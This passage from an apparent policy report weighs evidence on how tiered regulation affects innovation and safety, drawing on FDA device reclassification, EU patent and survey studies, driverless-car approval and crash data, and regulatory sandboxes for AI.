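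The December 2025 version partly addresses this. Reports about the moved devices from people other than manufacturers also fell. Recalls, which a firm can hardly hide, fell to roughly half those of the comparison devices, starting about seven years after the move. This is good supporting evidence, but the recall records begin only in 2000, so nobody can check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the move.

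### Lawsuits and the age of a product

Rogers argues that a device can become safer when its maker no longer needs clearance, mainly because the maker faces more liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many makers of Class II devices a defence against injury claims. When a device moved to Class I, it no longer had clearance, so its maker lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries.

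Consistent with this account, safety improved most at large companies, which have assets to lose, and less at small ones, which can escape a big claim through bankruptcy. A further check comes from 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Most of their makers already lacked the legal defence. Rogers found that more new firms entered, with no detectable change in safety.

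The 2015 result is probably more useful for AI policy. Moving an AI product to a lighter tier would expose its maker to more lawsuits only if the stricter tier had shielded the maker from them. If it had not, the 2015 moves suggest that lighter rules for well-understood, low-risk products bring in new firms without measurably reducing safety, but not that dropping a review makes such products safer.

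Rogers also finds that the effect of a move depends on the technology's age. Testing before sale reveals a good deal when a technology is new, because nobody yet knows all the ways a device can fail. Another review adds less once engineers have written the known failures into standards. Rogers estimated the effect of each move separately and compared it with how long that type of device had existed. The estimated effect on safety turned from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I.

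Those ages are more exact than the evidence allows. The 30-year figure is based on a few dozen device types at most. For the moves to Class I, the link between age and safety could easily be chance when Rogers counts serious events instead of measuring their share of all reports. Both numbers are harder to accept than the general idea that a regulator can relax its rules more safely once it knows how a product fails.

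### From contact lenses to chatbots

The FDA did not choose which devices to reclassify at random. In 1998 its criteria for moving a type to Class I included no recent reported deaths and well-understood characteristics. Fiedler doubts that the results for devices moved out of Class III would hold for others in that class, because the ones that moved had very different profiles. He also asks why the FDA had originally put the Class II devices and their supposedly similar matches in different classes. Rogers accepts that the estimates apply to the safer devices within each class.

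The study therefore shows what happens when a regulator relaxes the rules for products it has good reason to think safe. A legislature that exempted every hiring tool at once would have no such reason, because it would have no record of which tools work.

Taken literally, an age limit of 30 years would keep a medical chatbot launched in 2026 in the strict class until 2056. Calendar age is a poor measure for software. Common failures can appear much faster in a service that holds a million conversations a month than in an implant that surgeons fit a few thousand times a year. But providers update software far more often than manufacturers change the material of a contact lens. A better measure would be how much evidence exists about the current version.

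The comparison is also limited by the difference in cost. By the survey's averages, moving from Class III to Class II saved a firm about $51 million. The $100,000 scenario test in the earlier examples costs about a five-hundredth of that, so abolishing it is unlikely to raise patents by 140%. The devices that moved also remained subject to injury claims and mandatory reports of serious events, but no database of such reports will include an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects.

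For riskier products, other research supports careful testing. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used an economic model to weigh the information gained from testing medical devices against the delay it causes. US policy was indistinguishable from the best policy in the model, while the EU, which had more lenient rules, could have gained from more testing. They add that monitoring devices after launch could bring further benefits.

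The EU has since tightened its device rules, and the effect is harder to measure. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on manufacturers' own accounts until 2026. Patents run from the day of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell a device under patent protection. A new economic model based on this predicts that three more years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. This figure estimates the effect of a remedy, under the model's assumptions, and does not count devices that the rules have prevented. The other new study surveys manufacturers, so it still relies on their own accounts.

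### What clear instructions are worth

Some of the burden of a strict tier comes from not knowing what the regulator wants. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first firm to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA with the firms that followed. The first firm waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimates that the delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

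Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code and were delayed as if they were unfamiliar, although the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for 15 years.

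The FDA shortened approval times for some medical devices by publishing guidelines that explained its approval criteria, without moving any of the devices to a lower regulatory class. Approval times fell by about 6.6 months for stents that release drugs, 5.5 months for other stents in blood vessels, 4.9 months for catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue and 2.8 months for heart valves.

*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* explains why guidelines help only up to a point. It follows Stern in separating uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what an application must contain. The maker of a chest-pain chatbot can learn from a guideline how many cases to test and which errors to count, but not how patients will misunderstand the answers.

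The AI Act's missing technical standards create the same kind of burden without protecting anyone. A start-up does not make its product safer by spending three months guessing what counts as an adequate test.

A firm has to go first before a regulator knows what to put in a guideline, and its rivals then benefit from what it paid to learn. Small firms seem to avoid going first. FDAnews reports that they made up 6.9% to 17.2% of first entrants in medical devices, compared with 36.4% to 54.5% in pharmaceuticals. The two industries differ in many ways, so guidelines can't account for the whole gap.

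Secrecy can keep those lessons from spreading. Rogers recounts that the FDA waited about ten years to reclassify daily-wear contact lenses because the key data were in confidential applications from manufacturers. An AI regulator could avoid such a delay by publishing the methods and summary results of early tests while keeping the test cases private.

### Patents after three European initiatives

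Patent data also provide the broadest test of whether European rules reduce invention. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, examines the AI Act, the Green Deal on climate, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. It counts applications to the European Patent Office in the technologies each one targets.

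None of the counts fell. AI applications from the EU grew by 98%, compared with 79% for the United States and 102% for the rest of the world. Green applications also grew faster in the EU than in the United States. After the GDPR took effect, however, privacy technology applications grew by only 23% in the EU, compared with 47% in the United States.

These figures count against the claim that European invention collapsed, but they provide almost no evidence about the effects of the AI Act's requirements. Tomić and Dragičević date the Act to the Commission's proposal of April 2021, and their only later data are for 2021 as a whole, which includes the months before the proposal. Most duties for high-risk uses will not begin until December 2027. At best, the paper measures whether the proposal deterred inventors within a few months.

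The comparison between countries is also weak because the AI Act applies to firms that sell in the EU, wherever their inventors work. If it discouraged American and European inventors equally, both counts would grow more slowly and the difference between them would not change. The EU was also spending heavily on research and computer chips at the same time. Tomić and Dragičević find that this spending moved so closely with the new rules that they cannot separate their effects, and they attribute the growth to the two together.

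They regard the GDPR as the cleaner test because no large spending programme came with it. To check whether trivial patents explained the European shortfall, they recounted only higher-quality patents, and the EU moved ahead, with growth of 71% against 44%. But they defined high quality as having applicants in several countries or inventors in at least three, which partly measures international teamwork. This definition favours the EU, because a team from Paris, Munich and Milan qualifies while one based entirely in the US does not.

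Another of their tests compares the EU with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before the GDPR. The EU's share of patents in privacy technology ended up 4.6 percentage points below the mix's. To check whether this was chance, they ran the same test on 11 other countries. The EU ranked third of 12, and the probability of ranking at least that high by chance is 25%. Even for first place, the probability would have been one in 12, or about 8%, so the test could not have met the usual 5% standard however large the GDPR's effect.

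### The 2% figure

Tomić and Dragičević compared research and development spending as a share of the economy in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They attribute about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States to regulation. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research budgets explained far more of the gap.

The measure of regulation is a general index of product-market rules. It does not track the GDPR or the AI Act, so the result cannot show what either law did. The six factors add up to about 155%, so the percentages cannot be read as shares of a total. Some of the other factors could also be effects of regulation. If strict rules led software firms to set up elsewhere, the loss would appear in the calculation as a difference in the mix of industries.

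The 2% is evidence against the common claim that red tape explains the whole transatlantic gap. Countries with stricter general rules do not spend noticeably less on research once other differences are taken into account. EU research spending did not decline, but that is a low standard for an industry that is growing everywhere. Between 2018–20 and 2021–23, it rose by 4.4% as a share of the economy, compared with 10.5% in the United States.

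The paper's evidence on migration is weaker. More AI patents pair an American inventor with a European applicant than the reverse, which Tomić and Dragičević take as evidence against a brain drain. But the records list inventors by country of residence. A researcher who left Berlin for California counts as American, so the data can't show whether European researchers have moved away.

### Delays that firms report

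*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026), a study closer to the chest-pain service, examined approvals of AI health devices, patent filings and venture capital over six years. It also found little effect, with no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement apart from a difference between EU and non-EU averages in one source. These findings cover only the effects of anticipating the high-risk duties, since AI medical devices have until August 2028 to meet them. Device makers may face more work then. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that machinery makers won relief from complying with two sets of rules in parallel, while device makers did not.

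Firms give a gloomier account. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, covers a survey by The App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60% of small European developers said regulation had delayed their products, as did 44% of small American ones, who had no comparable law. The difference of about 15 percentage points is therefore a better guide to what European rules add than the 60% figure, though it could partly reflect differences in what the firms make.

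The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) shows more mixed results than the coverage suggested. The 557 firms included 123 from the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply. Only 14% of developers called their delays significant. About a third had removed or downgraded features, most often in data handling and safety checks. Some of those changes may have made products worse for customers, though others may be changes the rules were meant to bring about. Sixty-one percent of firms expected regulation to speed AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption.

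Reported delays and steady patent counts can both be right, because a product that launches late can still produce a patent.

The App Association also published an estimate that delays cost the average small firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of this is savings that firms supposedly missed because new AI tools reached them late. According to a footnote in the association's summary, the calculation multiplies a typical firm's operating costs of $1.75 million by the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays, and two assumed adjustments. It leaves out how much the firms save, which was a median of 8.9% of costs in the survey. Including that figure cuts the missed savings for a year's delay from $313,000 to about $28,000.

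### Compliance costs and size thresholds

In the same survey, the largest group of firms, 43%, expected compliance with AI rules to cost between $5,000 and $25,000 a year, or 50 to 200 hours of staff time. Another 26% expected up to $100,000, and 5% expected more. For a firm with the survey's median revenue of $2.15 million, $25,000 is a little over 1% of sales and $100,000 is nearly 5%.

These estimates are guesses about duties that mostly had not taken effect. They leave out sales lost during delays, features that firms decided not to build, and founders who gave up before starting a company. They also omit benefits. If a test stops a hiring tool from rejecting qualified people, the employer and the applicants gain, but the survey includes only the provider's costs.

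An average across all firms also hides the difference between tiers. Compliance might take the film chatbot's provider a few hours and the maker of a hiring tool many weeks.

Lawmakers often exempt small firms, as Colorado did in its 2024 act for some deployers with fewer than 50 staff. But a sharp threshold can discourage firms from growing. Suppose a duty costing $100,000 a year begins with the fiftieth employee, and each new employee adds $30,000 a year to profits. A firm with 49 staff would lose $70,000 a year by hiring one more person. It would have to hire four at once to come out ahead, so it might stay small or use contractors.

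A threshold distorts firms' decisions more when the duty it triggers costs more relative to their revenue at that point. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's fullest duties begin, a $1 million evaluation is 0.2% of revenue and is unlikely to affect its plans. For a 50-person firm with $5 million in revenue, a $100,000 cost is 2% of revenue and could affect its plans. Phasing in the paperwork as a firm grows would make the increase at the threshold smaller.

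### Who pays

A strict tier burdens small and inexperienced firms most. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, firms with the least experience of its procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. The firms with the fewest assets also increased their patenting most. Stern's finding that small firms seldom go first is consistent with this. National patent totals can hide the effect, because a few large companies can keep a total rising while small ones give up.

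Heavier tiers also hurt customers by raising prices and keeping some products off the market. Procedure prices fell after devices moved to Class I, which gives some idea of the scale, although the drop reflects competition in a field where the products were simple and their failures well known.

When an AI system in a lighter tier fails, the people it hurts bear the losses. Lawsuits can shift those losses to the maker, but they work worst against the small newcomers that gain most from lighter rules. Rogers, too, proposes requiring such firms to carry liability insurance. The premium would be another fixed cost for a start-up, but it would depend on the danger, so the film chatbot's provider might pay very little.

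## Supervised trials in automated driving and regulatory sandboxes

Moving a class of products to a lighter tier affects all of them at once. A regulator can be more cautious by allowing one product under limits, monitoring the results, and then widening or withdrawing the permission. This approach is most developed in automated driving. Financial and medical regulators run smaller trials called regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules.

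### The conditions a car is approved for

Regulators approve a driverless car for an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its software is designed to work. A robotaxi's domain might include Phoenix city streets but exclude snow. If conditions fall outside the domain, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

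Automated valet parking has one of the narrowest domains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows a car to park itself only within a defined parking area and at no more than 30 km/h. In one test, testers place an object representing the smallest person the car can detect in its path at eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve, at the foot of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop, then drive on once the path is clear. Other scenarios test whether it avoids someone who steps out from a hidden spot and whether it gives way when leaving a space.

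The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand extra scenarios, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a hiring tool sets its own pass marks. But the carmaker still specifies the smallest person its system can detect. If it chose a standing child, the basic tests would not cover a crawling one unless the authority asked for that scenario.

An operational design domain also limits use more firmly than an "intended purpose" under the AI Act, which is only the provider's description. The parking system must check that it is inside its domain before it starts.

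### Why mileage alone cannot prove safety

The obvious way to test driverless cars is to drive them a long way and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far they would have to drive. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)^n, which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

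A fleet that does have crashes needs many more miles. The table gives the distances for deaths, injuries and crashes, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
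| Its own failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For deaths, the hundred cars would need about 500 years.

Ten years later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has nearly reached the smallest of the figures for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But the 275 million mile figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but comparisons of this kind usually count crashes regardless of fault. With one death counted, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo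 has also updated its software many times, so many of the miles were driven by earlier versions.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence, such as simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. They wanted rules designed to generate knowledge, with scheduled reviews at which regulators could change the requirements.

### How the UN method combines its tests

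In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which follow much of that advice. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer does this with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

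Much of the evidence comes from simulation, because a computer can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times. If engineers simulate a child running out from behind a parked van, and try ten values each for the car's speed, the child's speed, the light level and the distance between car and child, they have 10,000 versions of the scene. On a test track they could stage only a few dozen, using a dummy. Manufacturers have to demonstrate that their virtual tools are credible, and the track tests show whether the real car brakes where the simulator predicted. Trials on public roads then expose the car to situations that nobody thought to simulate.

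Auditors also examine how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the system's life. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor and report how the cars perform, and each car must record safety data. These kinds of evidence fill each other's gaps. Simulation covers many versions of known dangers, road trials and monitoring reveal unknown ones, and auditors check whether the company would act on what it learned.

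The forum's records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to win approval for a car that does well only on a published list of scenarios. It also means approval depends on whether officials can find the weak point in a safety case written by people who know the car far better than they do.

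The forum adopted the rules in two versions because countries approve cars differently. In the EU, an authority certifies a vehicle before sale, while in some other places, including the United States, manufacturers certify their own. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027 as the target. The American version is not automatically binding, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law, according to the US road safety agency in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The international motoring federation welcomed the rules in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

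### Europe's cap on numbers

The EU's own approval procedure for driverless vehicles, in place since 2022, limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the Commission laid down the scenarios for valet parking so that it could lift the limit for that use first. It had told a member of the European Parliament, Maran (2025), that it planned to do the same for the other uses by 2026.

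Such a cap limits the damage from a bad approval while still producing evidence. If 1,500 cars each drove 35,000 miles a year, together they would cover 52.5 million miles a year. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, one year of that driving would be enough to measure their crash rate to within 20%, but measuring their death rate as precisely would take about 168 years.

The cap has not been the main obstacle so far. Replying to a parliamentary question from Bonte (2026), *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union*, the Commission wrote that the cap of 1,500 was far above current deployment. It said that few member states had traffic rules that allowed such cars on the road, and that companies testing across borders needed a separate permit in each country. A manufacturer's cars could therefore pass every safety test and still be barred from the roads in most member states.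 These delays do not make the public safer, and the Commission planned to reduce them by running cross-border trials under a single sandbox.

### What the crash records show

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on roads other than motorways, in the same cities and years, from 2021 to 2024.

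Companies had to tell the government about almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas people report only around half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the reports on 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, and 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars.

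Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, and their crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent overall.

With only 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement about what people would report, and on descriptions that the companies wrote. But human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so even if the researchers had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still have been 36% below the human rate.

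Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times the distance and shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the company would have expected from human drivers. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

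The two studies differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer crashes with injuries. This is partly because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. Waymo also adjusted the human figures to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both methods are defensible, so a regulator should choose one before seeing the results.

This is stronger evidence than exists for any chatbot, but it covers one company. Operators don't have to report how many miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a crash rate. A company that volunteers its mileage probably expects the figures to look good. The study counted 50 crashes worth reporting for Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, but nobody outside the company can say how many miles its cars drove over the same period. Requiring every operator to report its mileage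 would fix this at almost no cost.

### A crash that the tests had not covered

In October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is often the right thing to do after a minor collision, and the car would have passed a test of whether it left the lane safely. The danger came from an unusual combination of events. Another car caused the first impact, and the victim ended up underneath the robotaxi, where the software didn't recognise her. A list of scenarios could include a pedestrian in the road and a safe stop after a crash without a scenario that combines them.

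About three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and in 2024 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, fined it $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

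The department could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, and because taking the cars off the road harmed few people. It didn't have to prove in court that the whole fleet was defective. But the case shows that monitoring depends heavily on honest reporting. The data recorder in the UN rules will help if investigators can read it without going through the manufacturer.

One crash was extremely expensive for the industry. Teoh and colleagues list it with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and say that both shut down whole programmes. A firm that skips a useful test to save time therefore also risks its own business, at least where the public can see the failure.

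### How a regulatory sandbox works

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 for financial technology firms. An applicant has to show that its product is new, could benefit consumers, needs a live trial and is ready for one. The firm and the FCA agree on how many customers will take part, for how long, what the firm will measure and how it will compensate anyone it harms. The FCA can give the firm a restricted licence, waive or modify some of its own rules, or explain how it would apply them, but it can't waive an Act of Parliament. The FCA reported that in the first year 146 firms applied, 50 got in and 41 ran a test.

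*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering a sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. A firm with a 10% chance of finding an investor in some period would have a 15% chance after entering. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive, and they patented more.

Firms entered the sandbox in groups at different dates, so Cornelli and colleagues could compare early entrants with firms that had not yet entered but later passed the same selection. This is a good answer to the objection that the sandbox merely attracts strong firms, or that the FCA picks them, and that they would have found investors anyway. It deals less well with the possibility that firms apply just when they are about to raise money. Rogers avoided the same problem by excluding device moves that manufacturers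 had requested.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports positive externalities, meaning benefits beyond the firms that take part. If outsiders also gain, comparing participants with them will understate what the sandbox achieves.

None of this is evidence about safety. Investors may value a sandbox firm because a regulator has looked at it and its legal position is clearer, whether or not the trial found anything wrong with the product. To know whether sandboxes protect customers, researchers would have to compare complaints, losses and compensation after launch for products tested in a sandbox with those for similar products that never had a trial.

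### Sandboxes for AI

The FCA has since added a service called AI Live Testing, which helps firms decide how to evaluate and monitor AI systems they are ready to use with real customers. The first firms, including the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in late 2025. Financial rules already apply whatever technology a firm uses, so these firms mainly need to learn how to meet them. Nassr and Mueller (2026), in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, write that many of these firms struggle to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, and that others struggle to choose a fairness threshold. A live trial can show how often staff overrule a lending tool and whether they are right to, but not how much unfairness is acceptable.

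In 2024 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, started a similar programme for medical AI called the AI Airlock. The first round included five products, one of which predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are at risk. The regulator works with makers and the health service on questions that existing guidance covers poorly, such as how to detect false statements by a language model and how to monitor a product after sale. A product that finishes the programme still needs the usual approval, so the Airlock relaxes the rules very little. Makers benefit mainly by learning what evidence the regulator will want, and Stern's study of medical devices suggests that this knowledge can save months.

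The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. A provider agrees on a plan with the national authority, tests under its guidance and receives a report at the end, which it can use to help show that it complies with the Act. A provider that follows the plan and guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for any harm to other people. Small firms generally take part free of charge.

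The original deadline was August 2, 2026. A year earlier, only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to and sixteen had announced no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). The 2026 amendment moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission also proposed an EU-level sandbox, which its AI Office would run from 2028.

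The new national deadline still falls four months before the duties for hiring tools and other listed uses begin. That leaves little time for a trial whose lessons are meant to help other firms prepare. A start-up that entered a new sandbox in August 2027 and tested for six months would have to comply before its trial ended.

### Small numbers and few staff

Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. Even if all 12 had proved harmless and were a random sample of such products, the regulator could be 95% confident only that fewer than 22% of the rest were harmful. The sample is not random, because firms volunteer, officials choose among them, and a firm with something to hide has little reason to apply. A sandbox therefore cannot replace testing a random sample of the products on the market.

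Sandboxes also can't replace ordinary testing, because regulators don't have the staff. The appliedAI Institute found 142 German start-ups with a high-risk use in its sample alone. A sandbox that took 12 systems a round would need 12 rounds to admit one product from each. If sandboxes became the normal route to market, the queue would delay more products than the rules do now, and firms that already knew the officials would probably get in first.

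These objections rule out using a sandbox to decide which products may enter the market, but they matter less if its purpose is to learn how to test. One trial of a hiring tool can show that a proposed fairness measure gives unstable results with fewer than 500 applicants. If the regulator publishes that finding, hundreds of other providers can avoid using the measure with too few applicants. Officials should therefore choose products that raise different questions, even if some look less likely to succeed.

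### Which uses of AI suit a supervised trial

Driverless cars suit supervised trials because the operator can confine them to certain streets, a crash usually leaves evidence, and the operator can take the whole fleet off the road the same day. Other AI products share these features to different degrees.

| Use | Can the provider enforce limits? | Do failures come to light? | Can the provider withdraw it? |
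|---|---|---|---|
| Valet parking | Yes, the car checks where it is | Yes, mostly as collisions | Yes |
| Hiring tool | Largely, by employer and type of job | Only if someone compares outcomes between groups | Yes |
| Chest-pain service | Partly, by clinic and type of patient | Only if someone checks hospital records | Yes |
| Companion chatbot | Hardly, since users can raise any subject | Slowly, and often only within families | Yes, though users may be attached to it |
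| Downloadable model | No | Seldom, and they are hard to trace | No |

Some of these features depend on the trial's design. The chest-pain service could start in an emergency department, where its advice would be recorded but not shown to staff or patients, and nurses and doctors would treat everyone as usual. Its mistakes would harm nobody, and the doctors' diagnoses would reveal each one. Of 2,000 patients with chest pain, at least 200 would probably have acute coronary syndrome. If the service missed none of them, its true miss rate would probably be below 1.5%.

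The next stage would have to include people deciding at home whether to come to hospital, because they differ from those who come. A clinic could offer the service to its own adult patients, have a nurse ring back everyone the service told to wait, and check hospital records a month later. If misses stayed rare, the nurse could ring back only the doubtful cases. Supervision could then decrease as evidence accumulated, which a fixed tier doesn't allow. Scenario tests would still have to come first, because the nurse may ring too late to help a patient having a heart attack.

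A hiring tool needs less caution at the start but more record-keeping. An employer could run it alongside human recruiters for a few hundred vacancies and interview a random sample of the applicants it rejected. Without those interviews, nobody would find out whether the rejected applicants could have done the job, and the trial could look like a success even if the tool had turned away many good ones.

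A trial is much less useful for a companion chatbot, since harm may take months to appear and the conversations can't be confined to safe subjects. A provider could still limit the trial to adults and watch for signs of crisis, but the results would provide little evidence about teenagers. Once people have copied a downloadable model, the developer can't suspend or update the copies, so any testing that could change the regulator's decision has to take place before release.
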